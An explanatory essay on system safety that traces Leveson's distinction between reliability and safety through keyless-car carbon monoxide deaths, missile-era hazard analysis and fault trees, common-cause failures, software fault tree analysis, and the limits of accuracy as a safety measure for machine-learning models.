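# Safety as a System Property, from the Therac-25 to Machine Learning

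## Reliability, accuracy, hazards and safety

System safety is the branch of engineering that identifies how a machine, together with the people and procedures around it, can hurt someone, and tries to prevent this through design. Its central claim is that a part can do exactly what its designers specified while the whole system does harm. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, Leveson (2003) calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises when components operate together and cannot be determined by inspecting one component alone. Nancy Leveson, a software engineer, had been arguing this about computer programs since the 1980s, the decade in which the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The claim also applies to machine learning, because developers often vouch for a system by citing the measured accuracy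 of a model inside it. Judging that kind of assurance requires several terms that people often use interchangeably in everyday speech.

### A car in a closed garage

In the summer of 2017, Fred Schaub drove his Toyota RAV4 into the garage attached to his Florida house and went indoors with the wireless key fob, leaving the engine running. Twenty-nine hours later he was found dead of carbon monoxide poisoning. *Deadly Convenience*, a New York Times investigation (Jeans and De Puy Kamp, 2018), counted 28 such deaths and 45 injuries in the United States since 2006. The true figures could be higher, since no federal agency keeps full records.

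The *system* here is everything whose joint behaviour decides whether harm occurs: the car and its software, the fob, the driver, and the company that chose how the car should warn him. Each of these is a *component*. The *environment* lies outside the system and acts on it. Here it includes the closed garage and the door into the house. The boundary between system and environment depends partly on what one can change. A fire-rescue unit in Palm Beach County could not redesign cars, so it handed out carbon monoxide detectors and garage signs. The department later recorded a 30 percent fall in carbon monoxide incidents from vehicles, though this figure comes from one county and has no comparison group.

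A *requirement* states what a component must or must not do. In 2011 the Society of Automotive Engineers recommended that a keyless car sound or flash an alert outside the car when the engine is on, the doors are closed and the fob is gone. Toyota's models beep three times, which satisfies the recommendation. A *failure* occurs when a component does not perform its intended function, as when a beeper stays silent. Lee Griffin's death in Atlanta in 2022 may have involved no failure. According to *Toyota 'Smart Key' Wrongful Death Lawsuit Settled*, a report on CarComplaints.com, his truck was of a type that beeps three times, and he was probably still listening to music through noise-isolating earbuds when he got out. His widow argued that the truck was defective because it did not shut itself off. Toyota blamed the driver. The two sides settled on the eve of the trial.

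An *accident* is an unplanned event that causes death, injury or other serious loss. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to an accident under certain environmental conditions. In both deaths, the hazard was an engine still running after the driver had left with the fob, which wastes petrol on an open driveway but is deadly in a closed garage. *Risk* combines the likelihood of the hazard, the likelihood that it leads to an accident, and the severity of that accident. More than half of the 17 million new vehicles sold each year in the United States had keyless ignition by 2018, so the product of the two likelihoods is very small for any one trip in a keyless car, although the severity is the highest possible.

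An automatic engine shutoff reduces the hazard directly, without making any existing part less likely to fail. Ford's keyless cars switch the engine off after 30 minutes of idling without the fob, and General Motors spent $5 per car to add a shutoff in a 2015 recall. *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, still listed a federal shutoff rule as unfinished, 13 years after the agency had proposed extra warning beeps in the same rulemaking. The agency was studying how long a car can idle before the gas becomes dangerous.

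### Reliability as a probability over time

Reliability is the probability that something performs its intended function for a stated time under stated conditions. To put a number on it, engineers need an assumption about how failures spread over time. The simplest is a constant failure rate, λ: an item that still works has the same chance, λ·dt, of failing in the next short interval dt, however old it is. The surviving share R then shrinks in proportion to itself, dR/dt = −λR. Everything works at the start, so R(0) = 1, and the solution is

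R(t) = exp(−λt).

NIST's *Exponential*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the mean time to fail as 1/λ, where λ is a constant failure rate, and works through the case λ = 0.01. If the unit is hours, the mean life is 100 hours, but about 63 percent of the items fail by then, so the reliability R(100) is 0.37. A constant rate fits the flat middle of the bathtub curve, in which failures are frequent among new items, then rare and steady, then frequent again as items wear out. NIST defends assuming a constant rate because most components spend most of their lives in the flat part.

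The formula also lets engineers calculate a machine's reliability from that of its parts. If the machine needs all its parts, and they fail independently, its reliability is the product of theirs and its failure rate is the sum of theirs. A hundred parts with a mean life of 10,000 hours each (λ = 0.0001) make a machine with λ = 0.01, whose mean life is 100 hours. This is why engineers spend money on better parts and on spares.

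But the failure rate λ counts every failure equally, whether it dims a dashboard lamp or releases a brake. It excludes behaviour that matches the specification, so an engine that idles all night because nobody pressed the button adds nothing to λ. The rate also depends on the stated conditions. Leveson gives the example of bird strikes, which are far more likely to bring down an aircraft at Midway Island than at most other places, so a rate averaged over all airports understates the risk of flying from Midway. The model fits software even less well, because code does not wear out. A program with a design fault gives the same wrong output whenever the same circumstances recur, so its failure rate depends on how often those circumstances occur.

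### Safety, whether or not the thing works

Leveson's 1986 survey, *Software Safety: Why, What, and How*, set a different definition beside reliability. A system is safe to the degree that hazards leading to accidents (the survey uses the older word "mishaps") do not arise, whether or not the system performs its intended function. That last clause cuts the tie between the two properties, and all four combinations become possible:

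| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable** | A munition that fires on command and at no other time; a car that starts at every press and stops itself when the driver has gone | A munition that fires on every signal, stray ones included; a car that idles faultlessly in a closed garage |
| **Unreliable** | A munition that never fires; a car that will not start | A munition that may ignore the command and may go off in the lorry; a car whose brakes fail now and then |

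Leveson uses a munition to show how reliability and safety can conflict. The more readily it fires, the more it endangers the people who store and carry it. Adding interlocks, devices that block firing until a safe condition holds, can make it much safer but less reliable. As a hypothetical example, suppose the firing circuit works 99 times in 100, and the designer adds two interlocks that each release when they should 99 times in 100. The munition now fires on command with probability 0.99³, or about 0.97, which means two more duds in every hundred shots. But if each interlock wrongly stands open one time in 1,000, independently of the other, a stray signal gets past both only one time in a million.

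Ordinary ways of making equipment stronger can also create a conflict between reliability and safety. Leveson notes that building a tank to withstand far more than its working pressure, a standard way to make rupture rarer, often creates new dangers of explosion if the tank does rupture. The conflict also occurs in products without software. CPSC, the US consumer product safety agency, recorded 96 deaths of children trapped in refrigerators, counting from 1973, and warned owners about doors with self-latching mechanisms. The latches worked as intended, but they kept children from getting out. CPSC's *The Purposes of the RSA* explains that federal rules had required doors that open from the inside since October 1958, usually by means of a magnetic latch. However, many older refrigerators stayed in use or were abandoned where children played.

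Leveson also wrote in the 1986 survey that the safest system may be one that does not work at all. This is true of a car in a driveway but not of an airliner at cruising altitude, where losing the engines is itself the hazard. Her later paper draws the same contrast between nuclear plants, which can rely on shutdown, and aircraft, which cannot always do so. Even a shell that fails to explode endangers whoever digs it up. A system can be unreliable but safe, as in the lower left cell of the table, only if it is harmless when it stops working. For other systems, reliability is a large part of safety. Leveson accepts that reliability and safety overlap but denies that they are the same.

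### Verification and validation

Engineers check a product through verification, which answers the question "did we build the system right", and validation, which answers "did we build the right system". This is the wording in *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters. To verify the keyless car's warning, a technician closes the doors, carries the fob away with the engine on, and counts three beeps. To validate it, someone has to find out whether three beeps bring a driver back, including one who is elderly, distracted or wearing earbuds.

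A product can pass the first check and fail the second. According to a company document cited in a lawsuit, Toyota engineers noticed that Mazda's cars beeped six times outside and concluded that Toyota's warning was inadequate. A Toyota quality manager testified that his colleagues in North America had discussed adding flashing lights and a distinct tone with headquarters in Japan, which rejected both features. Toyota declined to tell Jeans and De Puy Kamp why.

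Kroll and colleagues argue that verification and validation tend to check only whether components meet their specifications under assumed conditions, and that neither generally captures how the assembled system behaves in real use. This seems a fair criticism of common practice but a less fair one of validation in principle, because "the right system" can mean one that does not poison its owner with exhaust fumes. To test for that, though, somebody has to think of the garage and the earbuds beforehand.

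### What accuracy measures

Suppose a carmaker wants a device that does more than beep. It would use the seat sensor, the doors and the strength of the fob's signal to judge whether the driver has left for good, and stop the engine if so. A programmer could write rules for this, but a machine-learning engineer would collect, say, 10,000 recordings of people parking, have assistants label each one "gone" or "coming back", and let a computer fit a function to the examples. This function, called the *model*, contains many adjustable numbers, and training changes them little by little so that the outputs match the labels more often. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) likewise describes predictive models as maps from inputs to labels, scores or forecasts. The language models behind chatbots are also fitted functions, but they map a stretch of text to a likely continuation.

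A model with enough adjustable numbers can match its training examples by something close to memorising them. So before training starts the engineers set some of the recordings aside, perhaps 2,000, and the model never trains on these. Afterwards they run it on each one and compute

accuracy = (held-out cases where the output equals the label) / (all held-out cases).

With 1,960 matches the accuracy is 98 percent. The held-out cases stand in for future ones, which is reasonable as long as future drivers, cars and garages resemble the recorded ones. (Engineers often keep a further slice of data for choosing between versions of a model and call it the validation set. That is a different sense of the word from the one above.)

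Accuracy resembles reliability because both measure agreement with a target stated in advance. Accuracy uses labels as the target, and reliability uses the intended function. If a model errs with probability e on each case, independently of the others, the probability of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. For small e this is close to exp(−en), which is the reliability formula with cases in place of hours and the error rate in place of λ. At 98 percent accuracy, the probability of parking 100 times in a row without a mistake is about 0.13. This conversion is valid only if errors are independent and future cases resemble the test cases, and an accuracy figure alone establishes neither. Pan and colleagues therefore treat average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability and deny that it is a claim about dependable service over time.

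Accuracy leaves out the same kinds of information as reliability does. The model scores 98 percent whether its 40 errors are all needless shutoffs, which annoy people, or all engines left on in closed garages. A prediction can also match its label and still be unsafe. A driver who means to be indoors for five minutes is labelled "coming back". If he then falls asleep on the sofa, the prediction matches its label, but the engine keeps running.

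*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy fails to capture much even of reliability. The paper studied agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. Their accuracy is usually the average share of tasks they complete. Two agents could each have an accuracy of one half, one by always succeeding on the same half of its tasks and the other by having a 50% chance of success on every task. The paper's consistency measure averages (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed on a given task, so the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the researchers found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

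The same paper lists safety as one of four dimensions of reliability, which goes against Leveson's usage. Either usage requires *hazard analysis*, under whatever name. Even if the intended function includes "and harm nobody", so that reliability covers safety by definition, someone must still work out which states are harmful and how they could come about. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a constraint and the expected severity when it does. Though they count safety as part of reliability, they leave it out of the overall reliability score, because averaging would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and catastrophically in the remaining 1 percent.

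Kroll and colleagues classify benchmark scores as component properties, which they consider necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. An example from Pan and colleagues illustrates why the scores are not enough. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the wrong repair follows, although no single part seems to have failed. It is more doubtful that scores are necessary, at least high ones, because a plain timer behind the carmaker's model would limit the harm even if the model guessed badly, provided the timer's limit were short enough for a closed garage.

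## How missile programs made safety a separate engineering task

Until the 1950s, engineers learned mainly from accidents which designs were dangerous. Hazard analysis became a separate job when the US Air Force started building nuclear missiles, because an accident with one could do too much harm for engineers to keep learning that way.

### Fly, fix, fly

Engineers called the older practice fly-fix-fly. After a crash, investigators worked out the causes, designers changed whatever had been at fault, and the change eventually entered standards and regulations. This works well for products that change slowly. Leveson points out that commercial aircraft designs do not change dramatically over time, so lessons from old accidents still apply. But fly-fix-fly can only prevent accidents like those that have already happened.

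The Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, with 8,547 deaths, and the accidents were usually blamed on pilot error. Some engineers disagreed. The history in the Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) begins with William Stieglitz, who argued in 1946 that safety had to be designed into aeroplanes just as performance was, and that a manufacturer needed a safety group as much as a weights group. He also saw that such a group would struggle to justify itself, because when no accident happens, nobody can prove which design feature prevented it.

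The Air Force developed Atlas and Titan, its first intercontinental missiles, in the 1950s under intense political pressure. Every designer, manager and engineer on these projects was responsible for safety, but nobody was specifically assigned to it, and problems at the interfaces between their parts went unnoticed until it was too late. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during tests within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. Because the missiles had no pilots, these accidents could not be blamed on pilot error.

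Leveson quotes a 1984 Air Force manual on several of the accidents. In one silo, counterweights balanced the elevator that carried the missile to the surface. Their designers had considered only raising a fuelled missile to fire it, but in a test the crew had to lower the fuelled missile to drain it. The drive mechanism held the load until the last five feet, when the missile dropped. The accident widened the silo from 40 feet across to about 100. At another site, managers continued a test against the safety engineer's advice, despite a dangerously high oxygen concentration in the silo, and a fire destroyed a missile. Elsewhere, a single failure in a hydraulic system brought down a 120-ton door and killed five people. Launches failed because someone had fitted gyroscopes or electrical plugs the wrong way round, or had skipped steps in the procedure.

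The investigations revealed so many deficiencies that, by Leveson's account, the Air Force chose to retire the whole Atlas F system and speed up its successor, Minuteman. Safety was probably not the only reason, since Minuteman burned solid fuel and was easier to keep ready for launch. Still, the Defense Department concluded that fly-fix-fly was too costly for missiles in general and unacceptable for nuclear weapons.

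Programs easily return to the old habit of looking only at past problems. In 1999 a Titan IV rocket left an $800 million military satellite in a useless orbit. The program's risk analysis had covered only problems that had occurred on earlier launches. It rated the preparation of the software's constants as low risk because this step had never caused trouble, but the step contributed to the loss.

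### From a missile exhibit to a military standard

The Air Force opened a system safety office at its Ballistic Missile Division in July 1960. In April 1962 it published BSD Exhibit 62-41, the first safety specification for a whole weapon system. One Air Force Safety Agency passage dates the exhibit to 1960, but the exhibit's number and Leveson's account both point to 1962. The exhibit required contractors to analyse and classify hazards systematically, write a safety plan, and submit their procedures to the Air Force for approval. It covered only ballistic missiles, and only from initial design to assembly and checkout. Safety was weighed against other design requirements and did not override them.

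In the autumn of 1962 the director of the Minuteman program made system safety a contract deliverable. System safety engineers were supposed to change the equipment, while Minuteman's ordinary site safety rules protected people from the equipment as it was. For example, Boeing's *WS-133A Tactical Base Safety Standards, Minimum* (1962) required the crews who brought the missile bases into service to wear hard hats, keep their cigarettes 100 feet from a missile, and stop work if an electrical storm came within five miles.

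MIL-S-38130, issued in September 1963, extended the requirements to aircraft, spacecraft and electronic systems, and a 1966 revision added a broad study of hazards early in the concept phase. That same year, the Defense Department required safety programs in all its development and modification contracts, though the Navy's submarine reactors kept a separate approach. In the summer of 1969, the department replaced the specification with MIL-STD-882, a standard for all the services that covered a system's full life cycle. MIL-STD-882A followed in June 1977 and made the acceptance of risk a formal decision. Editions from 1984 on dealt with software, and those from 2000 on left most of the choice of methods to the contractor. The department issued the current edition, MIL-STD-882E, in May 2012 and amended it in September 2023.

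NASA adopted system safety after a fire in an Apollo spacecraft at Cape Kennedy killed three astronauts in 1967. Until then, its safety staff had concentrated on protecting industrial workers. NASA hired Jerome Lederer, who had headed the Flight Safety Foundation, and he built a program patterned largely on the Air Force's, with many of the same companies and engineers. Lederer wanted it to cover the attitudes and motivation of the people who designed and built the spacecraft, as well as hardware and written procedures.

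### Listing, ranking and controlling hazards

Hormuth (1977), an Air Force major who had worked as a safety engineer on an airborne command post, described the procedure under MIL-STD-882A in *A Guide to DOD System Safety Processes and Organizations*. The work starts with a preliminary hazard analysis, a list of hazards made early in the design. Each entry describes a hazard, its effect on other components and on the whole system, its severity, its probability where anyone can estimate it, and a recommended action. The entries have to be specific. In Hormuth's example, the hazard is fuel in the wrong place, not simply fuel.

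As the design becomes more detailed, engineers repeat the analysis for each subsystem and then for the subsystems together. The combined analysis, called the system hazard analysis, includes harm that a properly working subsystem does to the others. This is how routine paperwork came to include Leveson's point that accidents can happen without any failure. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft designers, illustrates the wider scope of safety analysis with a leaking fuel line. A reliability analyst would normally ask whether the leak puts the engine out of tolerance. A safety analyst also has to consider fire, lost range, uneven thrust, and the effect on anything else the engine was driving.

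Next comes ranking. Hormuth gives four categories of severity:

- I, catastrophic: may cause death or loss of the system
- II, critical: may cause severe injury or major damage
- III, marginal: may cause minor injury or minor damage
- IV, negligible: no injury or damage

Probability has six levels, from A ("frequent") to F ("impossible"). The two rankings together show which hazards need attention first. Hormuth also lists the highest acceptable probabilities. For a catastrophic event, the limit is one in a million, per hour for equipment that runs continuously and per operation for equipment such as a switch. For a marginal event, it is one in a hundred. These figures look more exact than the knowledge behind them. Hormuth admits that some qualitative techniques may be no more than "wild guesses". Leveson considers subjective judgements usually adequate early on, when numbers seldom exist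 and the important design decisions are still open. She cites an estimate that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions during the concept and requirements phases.

The final step is to control the hazards, in an order that BSD Exhibit 62-41 had already set out: first design the hazard out or minimize it, then add safety devices, then warning devices, and only then rely on special procedures. For the Atlas plugs that went in backwards, a designer could shape the plug so that it fits only one way round. Failing that, a circuit could block the launch sequence when the polarity is wrong. Next, a lamp could alert the crew, and last, a checklist could include an inspection by a second technician. Each step down the list depends more on people noticing the problem and acting correctly. In the keyless cars of the previous section, the three beeps are a warning device, and an automatic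 shutoff would be higher on the list.

The Air Force Safety Agency describes several hazards that engineers caught this way before anyone was hurt. A safety engineer working on the PAVE LOW helicopter found that a loss of voltage in a radar circuit would command the aircraft to fly at zero altitude, with no warning to the pilot. He knew that two other aircraft types used the same system and contacted their programs. All three types quickly stopped flying certain low-level missions until engineers corrected the fault.

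Statistical evidence is thinner. The Navy's F-4 fighters had no formal system safety program, and through 1981 they had 9.52 accidents from material failure per 100,000 flight hours. The rate for the F-14, whose airframe had such a program, was 5.77. The agency does not claim this as proof, because the F-14 was also a newer design from a different contractor. Better parts would also reduce accidents from material failure, so the comparison is even weaker evidence for system safety in particular.

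### The fault tree

A list of hazards does not show how each one could happen. The most feared event for Minuteman was a launch that nobody had ordered. Ericson's *Fault Tree Analysis* (2000) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories with inventing a method for studying it around 1961. Bell delivered its study of the launch control system in September 1962, and Boeing then applied the method to the whole missile system.

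A fault tree starts with one event that must not happen. The analyst writes this event at the top, asks what could cause it, and connects the causes to it through a gate. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough, while an AND gate means that all of them must be present at the same time. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at events whose probability can be estimated, such as the failure of a relay.

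Bell introduced the idea with a domestic hot-water tank. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written for a later version of Minuteman, reprints the example:

```
Tank ruptures
└─ AND
   ├─ A: relief valve fails to open
   └─ OR
      ├─ B: temperature sensor fails to signal the controller
      ├─ C: controller fails to signal the gas valve
      └─ D: gas valve fails to close
```

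In Boolean algebra, with a dot for AND and a plus sign for OR, the tank ruptures if A·(B + C + D). Three combinations, which Ericson calls cut sets, are each enough to burst it: A with B, A with C, or A with D. The relief valve appears in all three, so it deserves the most attention. The tree leaves out the possibility that someone has a hot tap running, which would relieve the pressure. Omitting lucky events like this makes the estimate overstate the risk rather than understate it.

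The Minuteman tree was far larger. One branch dealt with the Launch Enable System, which the Air Force had added partly to protect against accidental launch. Designers made the system fail in the armed state so that it would not make the squadron more vulnerable to enemy attack. Any of many single faults could therefore arm a missile's safety control switch, so the branch consisted mostly of OR gates. Arming the switch removed a barrier to launch but did not launch the missile. Leveson's munition involves the same conflict between safety and readiness.

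No company could draw the whole tree alone, so under Boeing's plan seven contractors each analysed the equipment they supplied, and an integrating contractor joined the trees and dealt with the interfaces. The hazards in the plan included anything that could lead to events endangering life, health, property and "the international relations of the United States".

Engineers also used the trees to compare designs. *Fault Tree for Safety* works through an example of an imaginary airliner that loses its steering on take-off. In a computer simulation of 100 million flight hours, this happened about 12 times. The analysts looked for the combinations of failures responsible, then assumed five design changes. Three were more reliable parts. The other two were a cover to keep loose objects out of the pedal linkage and a mechanism to stop one jammed valve from jamming the whole steering system. With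 these changes, the number of steering losses fell to about 4. Because the example is simulated, it shows how engineers used the method but is not evidence that the method prevents crashes.

### The arithmetic of gates

If the events are independent and rare, an OR gate adds their probabilities and an AND gate multiplies them. Suppose that each fault in the hot-water system has a probability of 1 in 1,000 over some period, and that faults persist once they occur. The OR gate gives 3 in 1,000. The AND gate multiplies this by the relief valve's 1 in 1,000, so the probability that the tank ruptures is about 3 in a million.

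Faults do not always persist, however, and how long they last matters a great deal. Let two safeguards fail at constant rates λ₁ and λ₂ per hour, and let their faults last τ₁ and τ₂ hours before someone repairs them. Both are out together only if one fails while the other is already out. The first fails in a given hour with probability λ₁, and the second is already out at that moment with probability of about λ₂τ₂. Adding the reverse order gives the rate of double failure,

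λ₁λ₂(τ₁ + τ₂),

provided that λ₁τ₁ and λ₂τ₂ are small. Say each safeguard fails once in 100,000 hours. Boeing's plan allows 48 hours for a fault that routine maintenance detects and repairs, and at that speed the probability of a double failure in ten years is about 1 in 1,200. If faults go unnoticed for six months instead, it is about 7 percent, with exactly the same parts.

Bell's analysts also found that when engineers can test only one of two devices, even very frequent testing only about halves the probability that both fail. In roughly half of the double failures, the untested device fails first, and testing the other one cannot prevent those. To the analysts' surprise, it made no difference whether the engineers tested the more reliable device or the less reliable one.

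### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If they are, the munition's two interlocks, which each fail once in 1,000 demands, both fail on the same demand once in a million.

Now suppose that 10 percent of each interlock's failures have a cause that disables both, such as damp in a common housing or a technician who sets both wrongly. Call this shared cause S, with probability 0.0001, and call the interlocks' separate failures X and Y, with probability 0.0009 each. Both interlocks are out if (S + X)·(S + Y), which Boolean algebra simplifies to S + X·Y. The probability is therefore about

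0.0001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00010081,

or once in 10,000. This is a hundred times worse than the first calculation, although each interlock is as reliable as before. The shared cause accounts for 99 percent of the total, so a third interlock in the same damp housing would hardly help. Moving one of the two to a housing of its own might help a lot.

Boeing's plan contains a general proof that when the same event appears in two branches that meet at an AND gate, multiplying the branches' probabilities always gives too low a result, so the analyst has to simplify the expression first. This correction works only for shared causes that somebody has thought of and drawn in both branches, so a tree that leaves out the damp still gives a probability of one in a million.

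Designers of nuclear plants assumed that their safety barriers would fail independently, because the barriers work on different physical principles and one cause is unlikely to defeat them all. This assumption let them calculate very low accident probabilities. Leveson notes that it no longer holds when software replaces physical devices, and that this slowed the introduction of computers in the nuclear industry.

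### Random failures in a correct design

Bell's analysts had little faith in their own totals. They warned that people tend to trust such numbers once they exist, "forgetting their shaky foundations", and recommended using the figures to find the critical parts of a system.

Two ground rules in Boeing's plan excluded much from those totals. Analysts were to assume that failures occur at random, and to start from the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated". Among the Atlas accidents, the falling door fits these rules because a hydraulic part failed, but most of the others do not. The counterweights were a design error, the reversed plugs were improperly connected, and the crews who skipped steps were not operating the system properly.

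Later analysts relaxed the rules somewhat. The Boeing guide for aircraft includes human error, with probabilities from flight simulators, though it describes collecting such numbers as slow and sometimes painful. Ericson includes components that work correctly at the wrong moment, such as a drawbridge that opens because someone pushed the button by accident. A fault tree can therefore include a design error if somebody suspects it. Giving it a probability is much harder, because a design error, like every error in a computer program, is present from the start and does not arise at a measurable rate as wear or breakage does. The counterweights were unsuitable for lowering a fuelled missile from the first drawing onwards, but this did no harm until a crew tried it.

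## How hazard analysis was extended to software in the 1980s

Engineers long kept computers out of most control loops where a mistake could kill someone. Leveson (1986) noted in *Building Safe Software* that the versatility and speed of computers were starting to outweigh this caution by the mid-1980s. Missiles and aircraft now included software, and anyone drawing a fault tree for one had to decide how to represent the software in it.

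### What the missile-era methods lacked

Analysts estimate a relay's failure rate from the records of many identical relays. They had no comparable records for software, because programs do not wear out as relays do and programmers usually wrote a safety-critical program for one machine, sometimes before that machine existed. In *Software Safety*, a teaching module for software engineers, Leveson (1987) judged extensive reuse of certified software infeasible at the time. A program that has been reliable in one place can also fail in another. NASA describes an air traffic control program that was very reliable in the United States but made no provision for both east and west longitudes. When controllers tried to move it to Britain, the map folded in half at the Greenwich meridian.

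Testing every case was also impractical. A program that reads just two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. Trying them all at a million tests per second would take about 585,000 years. Many control programs also store earlier inputs, which further multiplies the number of cases. Meanwhile, customers asked for failure rates such as one in a thousand years. On the evidence available to Leveson, software was orders of magnitude less reliable than that.

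Analysts needed to know more than how many errors remained in a program. Layton (1980), in *Software System Safety*, pointed out that the prediction methods of the day estimated how many errors a program would contain on delivery, but not where they were, what they would do, or in which phase of a mission they would do it. Programs were also replacing interlocks and other hardware safety devices, and the protection was lost unless programmers built an equivalent into the software.

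### Standards that required an analysis of software

*System Safety Program for Space and Missile Systems (1979)*, an Air Force standard also known as MIL-STD-1574A, required contractors to analyse the safety of their software. According to Leveson, it called for one analysis of the software and another of its interfaces with the rest of the system. It was less clear how contractors should carry out either analysis.

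Layton, a professor of aeronautics at the Naval Postgraduate School, reasoned that a program can do harm only through equipment, so he defined a software mishap as a command that equipment receives at the wrong time, in the wrong order, in the wrong manner, or when it should receive none. He proposed a top-down method because he thought it too slow and expensive to check whether the program might command each known hardware hazard. The method starts with a list of acceptable ways for the program's run to end. For a missile, the list includes a successful launch and an abort that leaves the booster and warhead safe. Any ending not on the list counts as hazardous. An abort without an alert to the operator is also hazardous, because an operator who does not know about it may try to operate the missile again.

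Layton's definition of a mishap covers only commands the program gives. Leveson's later list adds required actions that never happen and dangerous conditions the program fails to recognise.

Leveson's 1986 survey cites four papers on software from the System Safety Society's 1981 conference in Denver. She cited one of them, "Software and System Safety" by Ericson, the historian of the fault tree, for the claim that most accidents originate at the interfaces between subsystems. She cited it and another Denver paper for the finding that poor foresight in design and errors in the specification cause more software safety problems than anything else. Ericson blamed this partly on a division of labour in which computer scientists looked after the computer, engineers looked after the machinery, and few people looked at how the two interacted. If he was right, removing coding errors would not address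 the largest cause of accidents.

By then, researchers were adapting the missile engineers' tools to software. Thomas and Leveson (1981) wrote *Applying existing safety design techniques to software safety* at Irvine, and Taylor (1982) published *Fault tree and cause consequence analysis for control software validation* at Denmark's Risø laboratory. In March 1984 the Defense Department issued MIL-STD-882B, which included software hazard analysis among the tasks of a safety program. Two years later Leveson still doubted that procedures existed to satisfy such requirements.

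Notice 1, a July 1987 amendment, expanded the software work into separate tasks for requirements, design, code, testing, the user interface and later changes. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), or MIL-STD-882C, replaced both 882B and the Air Force standard. It dropped the separate software tasks so that contractors would analyse hardware and software together.

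### Working backward through a program

Leveson and Harvey published the best-known of the new methods, software fault tree analysis, in 1983. It extends an ordinary fault tree into the code. In Leveson's example of a hospital monitor, the top event is a wrong treatment, and one event further down is the computer failing to raise an alarm. From there, the analyst assumes the program has produced the dangerous output and asks what each statement must have done to cause it.

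Each kind of statement has its own small tree. An if-statement becomes an OR gate, because either the condition was true and the "then" part caused the event, or the condition was false and the "else" part did. For an assignment, the analyst replaces the variable with the expression assigned to it. If a program sets B to X − 5 and then calls a dangerous routine when A > B, the routine runs only if A > X − 5 was true before the assignment. Each step backward turns a condition after a statement into one that must have held before it. A branch ends when its conditions contradict each other, which means the event cannot happen along that branch, or when it reaches a program input that could cause the event.

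Leveson illustrates both endings with a loop in the programming language Ada. In plainer notation it reads:

```
read X and Eps
Err := Eps
I := 0
while Err ≥ Eps:
    NewX := F(X)
    Err := |X − NewX|
    I := I + 1
    X := NewX
```

The loop applies a function F to X repeatedly until two successive values differ by less than a tolerance, Eps. Suppose the machine needs an answer within the time that Max passes take. The event at the top of the tree is that the loop has run Max times without finishing.

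One branch supposes that the counter I had reached Max before the loop began. But the program has just set I to 0, and Max is greater than 0, so this branch ends in a contradiction. The other branch supposes that the loop itself counted up to Max. Working back through the passes, the analyst finds that this requires

|Fᴹᵃˣ⁻¹(X) − Fᴹᵃˣ(X)| ≥ Eps,

where Fⁿ(X) means F applied n times to the original X. Nothing in the program rules this out, so the branch leads to the input.

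Suppose F(X) = X/2 + 1, Eps = 0.001 and Max = 20. Each pass halves the distance between X and 2, and the difference after n passes is |X − 2|/2ⁿ, where X is the original input. After 20 passes, the difference is still at least 0.001 if the original input was about 1,049 or more away from 2. A reading of 500 gives an answer in time, but a reading of 5,000, perhaps from a broken sensor, does not. Testers who used only plausible readings would never see the delay. Once the programmer has found the path, they can reject readings beyond 1,000, or the engineers can add a second sensor.

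A full proof of correctness would have to show that the program always does what its designers want, which requires a complete specification. An analyst using a fault tree can ignore outputs that are wrong but harmless, and can stop following a branch at the first contradiction. Leveson reported that the few safety proofs attempted by then seemed to need much less work than proofs of correctness.

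The same narrowness limits the method. It covers only the hazards that someone has listed, and NASA warns that the result depends on the analyst's judgement about which hazards to examine and when to stop. Analysts who build an ordinary tree also assume that the processor executes the code correctly. J. W. McIntee relaxed this assumption for the software of a weapon's fuze by tracing the tree down to assembly language, in which each instruction corresponds to one processor step. He looked for single flipped bits that could arm the weapon early, and used the results to redesign the program so that it would detect the failure and call a routine named "DUD". The redesign gave up some readiness for safety, as the interlocks on Leveson's munition did.

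Timing is harder to represent in a fault tree, so Leveson and Janice Stolzy tried Petri nets, which represent a system as conditions and the events that change them. Mapping every state that a net can reach soon becomes impractical, so their procedure starts from the unsafe states and works backward to a critical state, from which the system could still move toward either a safe or an unsafe state. The designer then blocks the dangerous path with an interlock or a timer. The procedure may flag states that the system could never reach, but blocking those does not make the system less safe. As of 1986, nobody had tried the procedure on a realistic system.

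### Early trials

Leveson and Harvey tried software fault tree analysis on the program that controlled the flight and telemetry of FIREWHEEL, a scientific spacecraft. The program was about 1,200 lines of assembly language and had already been tested extensively. According to NASA, the analysis found that an unanticipated condition in the environment could have led to the loss of the craft. This result supports the method, since an analyst who started from the harm found something the testers had missed. But it was one small program, and nobody gave a second team of testers the same time to look for the fault.

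Analysts later applied the method to the shutdown software of a Canadian nuclear plant, covering about 6,000 lines of code in three work months. Full verification of the program's functions, which had a different aim, took 30 work years. The analysts found no errors, though the engineers added checks to the program as a result of the analysis. NASA counts this as a success, but it is weak evidence that the method finds errors, because the program may have contained none. NASA expects the effort to grow faster than the length of the program and suggests using the method selectively on large programs.

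### Run-time checks and safe states

Leveson thought analysis alone was insufficient, because it is complicated enough to contain mistakes and because removing every hazard in advance may reduce performance too much. She proposed using the fault tree to decide where a program needs checks while it runs. An assertion is a condition that must hold at a given point, for instance that X lies between −1,000 and 1,000. A watchdog timer triggers if the program has not sent a signal by a deadline, so it would catch the late loop whatever the cause. A monitor should be independent of the program it checks, so that one fault cannot disable both. It should also be simple, because every addition can introduce errors.

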